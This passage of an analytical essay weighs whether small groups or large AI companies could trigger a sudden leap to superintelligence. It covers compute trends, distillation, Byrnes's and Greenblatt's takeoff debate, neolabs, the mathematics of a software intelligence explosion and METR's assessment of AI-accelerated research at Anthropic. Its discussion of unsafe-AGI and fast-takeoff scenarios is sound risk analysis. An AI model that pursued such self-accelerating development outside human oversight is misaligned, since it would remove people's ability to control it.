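The requirements are also rising. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of calculation, the total number of operations grew about 2.5-fold a year, and the speed of the hardware used grew about 2.1-fold. Chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips can't explain the whole increase. If the trends continued, the median innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $48,000 a day, which is affordable for a well-funded startup but not for ten hobbyists.

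An invention that needs little computing power can still come from a large organization. Researchers at Google developed the transformer using eight older chips, though they had far more available.

### Many gains appear only at large scale

A method can also take few resources to invent and still help large developers most. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models while removing well-known improvements, one at a time and in combination, to see how much each had contributed. Together, these improvements gave less than a tenfold gain. When the researchers added other teams' figures for improvements they hadn't tested, the total was still less than a hundredfold.

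Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help more as compute increases. The main example is the switch from the LSTM, an older design for processing text, to the transformer. In the experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. The researchers extrapolated both trends to the compute used for a typical notable model in 2023 and estimated that the transformer would be about 350 times as efficient.

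Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that a transformer's lead over an LSTM keeps growing as compute budgets grow, even if nobody invents anything new. An observer who sees only the growing lead may mistake the effect of one old discovery for years of new ideas. A small group with a fixed budget would get much less of this apparent progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at around 10^16 FLOP, better methods may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of chip improvements under Moore's law.

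Their conclusion depends on a very long extrapolation. The largest model they trained had 29 million parameters, while leading models have hundreds of billions or more, and a small error in the slope of a curve produces a large error over that distance. They also did not cover innovations after 2023.

Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but suggest another reason for it. Compute was growing rapidly, so researchers may have looked for methods that suited large amounts of it. If compute had been scarce, they might have found methods that needed less. Barnett makes a similar point about scarcity. If they are right, the history of transformers reflects what researchers looked for, and it can't rule out a new method that needs only a few chips.

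The modest gains here don't necessarily contradict the 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues found in about two years, because "small" refers to very different amounts of compute in the two studies. Gundlach's figure of less than a hundredfold applies to runs of about 10^15 FLOP, while Nvidia's small, efficient model used over two million times as much. Mertens and colleagues also counted gains from better data, fine-tuning and teacher models, which Gundlach's experiments mostly didn't test.

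Small teams lack the money to train very large models, which can also make it harder for them to recognize a breakthrough. A method that would greatly improve a giant model may look mediocre when tested on eight chips, or even make a small model worse, so a small team could discover it and then discard it.

### How abilities spread from the leaders

Most small groups download a capable model instead of training one. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). The largest open-weight models are about a terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. In the data that Mertens and colleagues used, about 770 of the models were built from only 211 base models that other people had already trained.

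Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which trail the best public models by some months as of late 2026. The true lag is longer, because the leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released. There is no good recent measurement of the true lag, and a single number wouldn't describe it well, because a model can be close to the leaders on a familiar test and much further behind on long, unfamiliar work.

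MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, trail the leading AI companies, but they aren't small groups. According to figures Denain and Wu took from the companies' stock-market filings, MiniMax spent $141 million over a year on computing for research and development, and Z.ai spent $216 million. These amounts are 3 to 4% of OpenAI's spending in 2024, but at least 1,000 times the cost of renting eight H100 chips for a year at $2 an hour each.

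Followers can spend less because the leaders have already paid for the approaches that failed. Followers pick up ideas from papers and rumors, and sometimes just knowing that something can be done is enough. They can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training their own model to produce similar answers. Anthropic reported that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude this way.

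It is hard to tell how much distillation contributes, partly because there are figures for only three companies. Denain and Wu reasoned that a company that skips experiments should spend a larger share of its research budget on final runs. MiniMax's share was 22.6%, compared with 9.6% for OpenAI, which fits their reasoning. But Z.ai's share was only 12.3%, and MiniMax's falls to about the same level when its video models are excluded.

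Distillation can cheaply bring a follower close to the leader, but it is a limited way to take the lead because it needs a stronger model to copy and passes on abilities that model already has. It also requires access to the stronger model's answers. If a company used its best model only internally, outsiders could not collect those answers without stealing the model or hacking in.

### How long would a small group have to wait?

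A small group may want to train its own model, for example because nobody has released one with the ability it wants. Suppose a large developer has spent $500 million on a training run, and the small group rents eight H100s for a year at $2 an hour each, which costs about $140,000. The developer has bought roughly 3,600 times as much compute.

Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for the same ability threefold each year. The group would then be short by a factor of about 1,200 after one year, 400 after two, and 15 after five. It would catch up after about seven and a half years (ln 3,600 / ln 3). A group with $1 million a year could rent seven times as many chips, but it would catch up less than two years sooner.

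The threefold rate is a 2024 estimate that needs updating. It comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute required halved every 8.4 months (with a possible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a little under threefold a year.

Newer estimates of the yearly fall in training compute needed to reach a given ability vary widely. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found only about 1.6-fold with data and model size held fixed, which leaves out gains from better data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but calls its method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the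 least training compute, and combines the results across levels using subjective weights.

The table applies these rates to the same example. The last column assumes that the group keeps its budget fixed and each year gets 1.49 times as much compute as the year before, which is Epoch AI's recent figure for growth in chip performance per dollar.

| Yearly fall in the compute required | Wait with the same eight chips | Wait if chips also get cheaper |
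|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 17 years | 9 years |
| 3-fold (2024 estimate) | 7.4 years | 5.5 years |
| 10-fold | 3.6 years | 3 years |
| 60-fold | 2 years | 1.8 years |

The uncertainty about the rate matters far more than the exact price of the run. At 60-fold a year, in about two years a few people could do anything the leaders can do today. I don't put much weight on that row, though, because the cheapest models may get some of their efficiency from larger ones. And if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, a rate measured on large models could be faster than a group with eight chips would see.

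The group does not catch up with the leading developers at any of these rates. A large developer can use the same better methods, and Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier models has been growing fivefold a year. The group's compute grows only about 1.5-fold a year on a fixed budget. The group can therefore reach an old ability for less money each year, but it falls further behind the newest one.

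### When very many people can build it

A group can be dangerous without having the most capable AI. *AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020) describes a scenario in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI, meaning AI with general human-level ability, before anyone can build a safe version. Bergal thought this was especially likely if safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI, if software limits progress more than compute does, and if organizations are bad at keeping software secret. It would also be more likely if the computing power that individuals can afford grew quickly, and if unsafe AGI were a more straightforward extension of existing techniques.

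Bergal extrapolated from what she saw in 2020, when large organizations made most of the progress but smaller teams soon reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. That description still fits fairly well. Her condition about compute doesn't hold at the frontier, where compute has been the main limit, but it fits better below the frontier, where the required compute falls every year.

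The weak point in Bergal's main scenario is the order of events. With current methods, a large developer would reach a dangerous ability first, and many others would get it months later by downloading it or years later by training it. The scenario therefore requires the leading developers to fail to make a safe version in that time, which might well happen, especially if the interval is short. Bergal also described a second version, in which someone builds safe AGI first but it can't protect people from the unsafe systems that others make soon afterward. Open-weight models make this version easier to imagine, because nobody can recall them once they have been widely copied.

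Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises a similar but narrower worry that, soon after leading models become good enough to help novices make biological weapons, novices might be able to afford to train such models themselves. This could take two years or fifteen, depending on the rates in the table.

Advances by leading AI developers may help others reach dangerous abilities sooner. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) describes a possible "slipstream effect", in which large models automate AI research and find more efficient methods, so the compute needed for dangerous abilities could fall faster. Others would benefit only if the methods leaked or the models were available to them, and a company with a strong lead would have reasons to prevent both.

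A small group in late 2026 can therefore invent an important method, and can run and adapt a model that is months behind the best public ones. It can't train the most capable model with current methods. If it found a method that seemed likely to change this, it would probably need far more than eight chips to confirm that the method worked, and it would have to rent them from the kind of company it was competing with.

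## Could a new method let a small group leap ahead?

Leading models are expensive because of how developers now train them, and Byrnes expects a different method to replace the current one. In *Foom & Doom 1*, published in June 2025 and expanded in July 2026, he argues that language models will never become superintelligent, however much computing power goes into them. He expects someone to discover a method closer to how the brain learns, probably 5 to 25 years after he wrote. A small group could then go from obscurity to superintelligence within two years, on cheap hardware.

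### The brain as proof that a better method exists

Byrnes starts from the same facts Yudkowsky used in 2008, the small human genome and our closeness to chimpanzees, but draws a more specific conclusion. He thinks human intelligence comes mainly from a single learning method used throughout the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. The cortex has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and starts out with almost no knowledge. Yet with this one design, people learned to farm, do science and build rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah.

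Nobody knows how the cortex does this. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories, and Byrnes points out that a correct and complete one would let programmers write software that does everything the cortex does. No such software exists, so he concludes that at least one very powerful learning method is still undiscovered.

He guesses that this method could train an AI from scratch to human level on about one gaming chip. He also expects it to need a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the new method would take about 2 × 10^22. Ten H100s at full speed could do that in a little over three weeks, for about $11,000 at $2 an hour each.

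Byrnes doesn't defend this estimate in the post, and it depends on his own view of what the brain computes. One commenter objected that counting arithmetic operations misses the brain's particular strength, which is passing signals along a vast number of connections. By that measure, matching one brain might take 5,000 modern chips, though the commenter got this figure from an AI model and hadn't checked it. Another commenter put a human lifetime of learning at roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025. A well-funded start-up could afford any of these amounts, so hardware would not be much of an obstacle if a usable version of the method existed.

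The brain shows that very efficient learning is possible, but not that anyone will work out the method soon or that the first version to work on a computer will be anywhere near as efficient.

### Why he expects the last stretch to be short

Language models get most of their ability from imitation learning, or learning to produce what people would have written. This makes them useful quickly, but Byrnes thinks it also limits them to roughly what people already know. People learn from one another differently. Someone who hears a baffling remark usually asks what it means instead of repeating it. Children who grew up without a grammatical language have even invented their own, such as Nicaraguan Sign Language. Byrnes doubts that a language model trained on text without grammar would do the same.

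He compares the new method to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled person was hard, but it then took little extra work to make it far better than any person. An AI that learned like a brain would also have to learn from scratch. For years it would look pointless beside language models, which can already do so much. By the time it could do impressive things that they couldn't, its developers would have solved nearly all the hard problems.

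*Foom & Doom 1* estimates that getting from that point to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, has millions of person-years of research in the same gap. Byrnes expects each training run to last a couple of weeks, and he doesn't rule out a single run passing both thresholds within a week. Developers could quickly improve a human-level system by making it larger and faster, or by running many copies that share what they learn.

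None of this requires the AI to improve itself. Byrnes expects the new kind of system to have what Bostrom calls low recalcitrance, meaning it would be easy to improve, so ordinary human effort would be enough. AIs that do AI research might shorten the last part of the process. But he thinks an AI that is excellent at AI research would be excellent at nearly everything else too, so the critical period would already be over by then. He disagrees with Yudkowsky on this point.

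He also expects that the developers won't release the system beforehand or even use it much themselves. With such low hardware costs, they would have little need for revenue, and an engineer could achieve more by improving the system than by turning it into a product.

Christiano's objection, that companies would probably have found such a valuable shortcut already, applies here too. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely appear in a sudden leap that could have happened many years earlier. His counterexamples include Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases, which aren't very convincing, since nobody was spending billions of dollars a year to improve luggage, as companies are to improve AI. The nuclear chain reaction is a better example. It depended on advances in physics, and a leap in AI may depend on a similar advance in theory.

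### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments. He thought there was about a 3% chance that, before any larger, better-funded group built powerful AI, a small team would build a system that went from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, using less computing power than 32 H100s. He assumed that other groups weren't deliberately holding back for a long time, for example because of regulation. He described the 3% as his own rough view and said he would go slightly higher in a formal forecast, out of respect for people who think it more likely.

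Greenblatt's 3% estimate covers only part of what Byrnes predicts, so it is not the probability Greenblatt gives to Byrnes being right. Ten H100s would fit under Greenblatt's limit, but a rise that took six months would not count, even though Byrnes's range is zero to two years.

He gave higher odds for sudden progress in general. He put the chance of a jump worth at least two years of normal AI progress at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% at any point before extremely powerful superintelligence. Either kind of jump could happen inside a large company.

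Greenblatt also considered how the enormous investment in AI bears on the two views. People who expected gradual progress had predicted this investment, while the small-team view implied almost nothing about it. He thought this justified an update of roughly 2:1 toward gradual progress, which makes it fairly weak evidence. Someone who had given the small-team view a 50% chance should lower it to 33%, but someone who had started at 90% should only go down to 82%.

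He mainly argued that crude versions usually come first. An early version of the new method would probably waste a lot of compute, so it would first work on a large cluster. He expected someone to train a system that could automate large parts of AI research, using far more hardware, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Developers might also combine the early version with language models, and its benefits would then arrive gradually. His argument doesn't depend on language models becoming superintelligent, which he considered far from certain.

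He didn't think a simple core idea implied quick development either. He wrote that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but that the models still took many years of research.

Greenblatt also questioned the comparison with AlphaZero. In one training run, its predecessor AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player to above the best in 25 hours. This seems to support Byrnes, but a single run can make progress look faster than it is, and the final version was larger and trained for much longer. Greenblatt estimated that going from a skilled player to one far beyond any human would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. For general AI near the level of top experts, he expected each tenfold increase in compute to bring a much smaller gain, about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability.

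That difference could determine who can afford the full improvement beyond human level. Suppose Byrnes is right that a human-level run costs $11,000. Using 300 times the compute would cost about $3 million, which a start-up could pay. At 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute, the same improvement (about 5.5 standard deviations) would take roughly 40,000 times the compute and cost over $400 million. Better methods could lower either figure, but finding them would take time.

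### What would slow progress down?

Byrnes had expected this kind of reply. He argued that anyone who expects a smooth takeoff must name a specific bottleneck that would let the new method do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He couldn't think of one. He added that developers who got stuck could borrow tricks from some 100,000 papers that describe the brain in great detail.

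Greenblatt thought that to match top experts, early AI systems might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime. He expected this efficiency gap to take a while to close. During that time, progress would depend partly on how quickly people could get more chips.

Another commenter suggested that the brain might combine about 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover. Evolution works through small steps that are useful on their own, so a system with only some of these innovations should already do something useful. It might match an unskilled worker, or be intelligent but extremely expensive to run. Byrnes answered that a partial system could be useful in some way and still do nothing that language models couldn't. A third commenter pointed out that engineers who copy a finished steam engine piece by piece may have a machine that does nothing until they add the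 last part, even though the original engine's inventors developed it from simpler working engines.

They also disagreed about whether imitating people would help. Byrnes thought that a person who automatically repeated whatever others said would learn worse, and he expected the same of an AI that learned like a brain. Greenblatt replied that language models gain broad abilities from imitation, and that developers would look for some way to use so much human data. Evidence from Go partly supports both views. The original AlphaGo started from human games and was very successful, but AlphaGo Zero later did better without them.

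Byrnes's own comparison partly supports Greenblatt. Byrnes likened language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new method to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that, if the comparison holds, language models would automate a good deal of human work first, and the new method would beat the best people over a year or two using vast computing resources. That would be quite different from a small group's sudden breakthrough.

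In his July 2026 addition, Byrnes responds to the idea that AI improves through a long series of better methods. He thinks people exaggerate how much such methods have contributed to language models. He argues that the methods that did contribute helped mostly because language models depend heavily on data and compute, which a brain-like system would not. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that the next method will follow the same pattern, but it doesn't show that the next method will develop quickly. Greenblatt's efficiency gap remains a plausible answer to Byrnes's challenge, though nobody can measure that gap without an early version of the new method.

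### Language models as researchers, and the Riemann proof

Byrnes expected language models to help find the new method only as ordinary research tools, like a search engine or a programming library. He didn't think they would become good enough to do research on their own.

He had defended the idea that a simple method could stay hidden for a long time by pointing to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. Nobody had proved it despite a $1 million prize, and he suggested that the proof might turn out to be elegant.

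On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. It ran to about 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets computers check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge chose which approaches to pursue, and Claude proposed and developed the arguments. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Claude's advances went beyond Alpöge's command of some of the mathematics.

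No search engine does that, so Byrnes's forecast has failed in mathematics, although a person still guided this project. It also seems doubtful that imitation keeps language models close to what people already know. His broader claim is still open, because his example of what language models can't do was to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help. Understanding AI notes that the skill behind the proof may not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding.

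The proof gives some support to Byrnes's point about hidden simplicity. Anthropic used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*. That is still very long, and no one fully understands the proof yet. When mathematicians studied OpenAI's October proof of a related, weaker result, they found many familiar ideas that nobody had managed to combine, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. A new way for AI to learn could also turn out to be a combination of familiar ideas.

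But the proof doesn't show whether a brain-like method exists, how much compute it would need, or how quickly it would lead to superintelligence. Discovering such a method is also a different kind of problem, because a mathematician can use Lean to check whether an argument is valid, but researchers can only find out whether a learning method works by training systems with it, perhaps at several sizes.

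How the proof came about matters for who might find a new method. Byrnes had suggested that the hypothesis might not have been solved even if companies had spent billions of dollars on it. A very large AI developer then solved it, using an internal version of its model. If language models can help find new learning methods in the same way, the companies with the best unreleased models will have an advantage. Byrnes wrote that he wasn't sure he would care if language models made the discovery, since the danger he worries about comes afterward, but it makes a big difference to a comparison of small groups and large developers.

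### Start-ups that are looking for a new method

Many researchers have left large companies to pursue such ideas. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 new research laboratories founded over two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35% had released a commercial product.

Several companies are looking for the kind of method that Byrnes describes. Ineffable Intelligence, a British company, raised $1.1 billion in the first half of 2026 to build a "superlearner" that learns from experience instead of human data, according to Tech.eu's *AI* (2026). AMI Labs in Paris raised $1 billion for systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves. Ámbito's *Neolabs* reports that Flapping Airplanes, an American company, also raised $1 billion, to find ways of training and running AI with less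 data and compute. Researchers outside the largest developers now have substantial funding to look for such methods, though this doesn't show that the methods work.

The startup Recursive Superintelligence is trying to build AI that improves itself. It had about 20 people in April 2026, four months after its founding, according to The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million*. Its funding later reached $650 million. Its first goal is a system with the ability of "50,000 PhDs" that works on AI itself, according to one of its investors in GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*.

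The company published its first results in June, in Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026). Its system proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose the next one. It set records on three benchmarks:

- On a test of how quickly a program can train a small language model to a fixed standard, it cut the time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.
- In a contest to train the best small model in five minutes on one chip, its solution reached an earlier standard about 1.3 times as fast as the best previous entry, which dozens of people and hundreds of their AI agents had produced together.
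- On a set of 235 programs that control how chips do calculations, it closed 18% of the remaining gap to the estimated best possible performance.

These improvements are further evidence that AI can do more research than Byrnes expected. But the tasks were small and had clear scores, and the best solutions combined many changes instead of relying on one trick. That is closer to Hanson's long accumulation of small insights than to a sudden leap.

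In July, Recursive agreed to spend $410 million on Amazon's cloud over several years (Amazon, *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS*, 2026). At $2 an hour per chip, that would rent about 7,800 H100s for three years. This is nearly 1,000 times what a team with eight chips has, but less than 0.5% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, has even more money. Nvidia agreed in July 2026 to invest $5 billion in it. The start-up had no product but expected to increase its computing power tenfold within a year, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* puts the company's staff at over 50. It also reports speculation that the company has a model whose parameters keep changing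 as it reads, so it can keep learning after training. Such a model would remove one important difference between language models and brains, but the article relies on unnamed experts and a social media post.

### Small teams with a lot of money

These companies have few employees and far less compute than the leading companies, so they fit the definition of a small group. But they are well known, with famous founders, large investors and contracts with cloud companies, and the list has only 29 of them. A breakthrough by one of them could be sudden, but people would at least have known that the company was trying.

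A small group could make the discovery, since Barnett's catalog suggests that even important methods often take few chips to invent. If the new method performs worse than language models for years, few managers at large developers will want to take researchers off a profitable product to work on it. People who believe in the method would then have a reason to leave and start their own company.

A small group's chance of keeping its lead depends mostly on time and secrecy. If superintelligence followed within a week of the first impressive result, nobody else could react. Over two years, a large developer could hire away part of the team, buy the company or reproduce the method. Byrnes expects much of the early work to appear in public papers and code, which large developers can read too. OpenAI could have given 1,000 researchers ten H100s each to try such ideas, using less than 1% of the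 computing power it had at the end of 2025. Cheap training would let small groups compete, but it wouldn't make them more likely to be first than a company that can run so many experiments at once.

Some large companies may see a new method early because they have invested in the people looking for it. Nvidia and Google's venture-capital arm, GV, have each backed both Recursive and Flapping Airplanes. Investors don't automatically get to see a start-up's research, but Nvidia's deal with Safe Superintelligence included access to work the start-up had kept secret, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026).

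The efficiency of the first working version would also matter. If it needed 1,000 times a human lifetime's compute, as Greenblatt suggested it might, one training run would cost about $200 million at 2025 prices. Ten people with eight chips could not pay for that, even if they had invented the method. Recursive or Safe Superintelligence could, though perhaps only once or a few times. The largest developers could afford more runs if they made mistakes.

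## Could a fast takeoff happen inside a large company?

A leading company might be able to speed up its progress enormously without discovering the method that Byrnes expects. It already has AI that can do some of its research, and enough chips to run many copies. If the copies find ways to get more out of the same chips, the company can run more copies, which can look for further improvements. Forethought calls the extreme version of this process a software intelligence explosion. It needs no new chips, so it wouldn't have to wait for new factories or power plants.

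### How the loop works on fixed hardware

Suppose a company's data centers can run 10,000 AI researchers. If better software makes the AI twice as efficient, the same data centers can run 20,000. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so the next doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. Progress speeds up only if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the amount of work needed for each doubling.

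Economists summarize this with the number r, which plays the same role as the ratio λ/β that Shah and colleagues describe. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Cumulative effort means all the research that people and AIs have ever put in, not just this month's. If A is efficiency, R is cumulative effort, and both start at 1, then:

A = R^r

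To double A, R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), which is about 1.41 at r = 2 and 4 at r = 0.5. Since R is larger at the start of each doubling, each one takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. By then, however, the workforce has doubled. Dividing the work by the workforce gives:

Length of a doubling / length of the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2

This ratio is below 1 when r is above 1, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

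| r | First four doublings, in months | Time for eight doublings (256-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48 | 127 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 4 years |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8, 4.2 | 2.8 years |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3.0, 2.1 | 1.6 years |

At r = 2, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that even an endless series of doublings would take less than 21 months. Software can't keep improving forever on the same chips, so r would eventually fall and the explosion would end. The formula doesn't show how much the software would improve before then.

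The length of the first doubling also matters a great deal. Forethought's model of the loop has a separate parameter for the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research. If that speed-up cut the first doubling to one month, every time in the table would be six times shorter. Even at r = 0.5, there would be four doublings in 15 months before progress became very slow. An r below 1 therefore rules out lasting acceleration but still allows a year of very rapid progress. However, Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months, which limits how short a doubling can be if it requires a new model.

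### What r might be

Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports their central estimates, which range from 1.2 to 1.9, and concludes that diminishing returns probably wouldn't prevent an explosion. It also warns that the data are limited and the models very simplified.

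These estimates come from a period when researchers' hardware was growing quickly, but the loop is assumed to run on fixed hardware. If some of the past gains depended on growing compute, as Gundlach's results suggest, they would not continue on fixed hardware, and the loop's true r could be lower.

The table also assumes that AI has completely replaced human researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* examines what happens before that point. In its model, research consists of many tasks that depend on one another, so a surplus of finished code can't make up for a shortage of good decisions about what to test. Better technology gets more research out of each chip and also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. If that share falls too slowly, the company soon has a huge number of AI researchers waiting for a few humans. *What if automating AI R&D triggers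 an intelligence explosion?* finds indirect evidence that hard-to-automate tasks don't necessarily prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough.

### Would experiments hold the loop back?

The main objection is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. A million AI researchers sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results. They also run on chips, so each extra copy leaves less computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues treat computing power for experiments and computing power for running the AI researchers as two separate bottlenecks. The loop could also run short of computing power for training, or of human labor for tasks that AI can't do.

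The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that research labor (L) and compute for experiments (C) are equally important and both start at 1. A standard formula for their combined output is:

Research output = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Now suppose AI makes labor 100 times as plentiful while compute stays the same:

| σ | Growth in research output |
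|---|---|
| 2 | 30-fold |
| 1 (the limit of the formula) | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| Close to 0 | Almost none |

At σ = 0.5, output could never more than double, however much labor the company added.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate for leading AI developers of σ, which measures how easily research labor can substitute for compute. Two versions of their model gave opposite answers. In the baseline version, labor and compute were strong substitutes, so the feedback loop of AI improving AI could accelerate without more chips. The alternative version accounted for the possibility that experiments must grow with the largest models. It put σ close to 0, which means extra labor alone would achieve very little.

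The two versions count experiments differently. Suppose a company gets ten times as much compute for research, but its best model also takes ten times as much compute to train. The baseline version counts this as a tenfold increase in experimental compute, while the alternative counts no increase because the company can still run the same number of full-size experiments. Whitfill and Wu had limited data on research compute and wages, and it is still unclear which version better describes AI research.

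There are several possible replies to the pessimistic version. If a company's hardware is fixed, its largest training run can't keep growing, so full-size experiments need not require more and more compute. Many useful ideas also need only small experiments, as Barnett's catalog shows, although Gundlach's results suggest that small experiments can miss some of the best ones. AI researchers could learn more from each experiment by choosing it carefully and catching mistakes before running it. In practice, the leading companies also keep adding chips, so labor would not have to replace all the missing compute.

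### What METR found at Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders had little direct evidence of how AI affected the pace of research inside a leading company. Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR's estimate took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The evaluators conducted about 15 interviews and examined data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and the scores of unreleased models, but they did not try those models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the evaluators use its AI for free, mostly to analyze the data.

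Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times in its documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

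The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the result. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of the test tasks is distributed, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

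METR also doesn't know how far the result extends beyond tasks with clear instructions and easily checked answers. Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger. But METR may have underestimated the speed-up, since some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has sometimes understated how useful new models are in practice.

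### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Other sources of progress must therefore have sped up by more than the total did. For example, if half of the earlier progress came from growing training compute, progress from other sources must have tripled for the total to double.

METR thinks other causes played a large role in the speed-up in late 2025, but its subjective guess is that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. New training methods can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration when reasoning models arrived. On three of Epoch's four measures, reasoning models' scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models.

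Tadepalli makes a more specific objection in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026). A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments, even if the growth of its main training runs doesn't speed up. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

Software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this formula, doubling both inputs doubles a company's progress, but getting the same result from labor alone would take about 3.5 times as much labor. When Tadepalli counts the added research compute separately, AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50%. The feedback from AI would then be weaker than it would be under METR's guess, and having plenty of chips would matter even more.

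METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It counted compute for experiments, so the finding bears directly on Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic version. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the assessment and isn't confident in its conclusion. Anthropic was also adding chips throughout, so its experience doesn't show what would happen on fixed hardware.

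A doubling of speed also doesn't prove that r is above 1. Better tools could speed up progress once, after which it continues at the new pace or slows again. To show that the loop sustains itself, researchers would need to see each improvement in AI speed up progress further, after separating out the effects of extra chips and staff.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

Readers can't check much of this themselves. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks.

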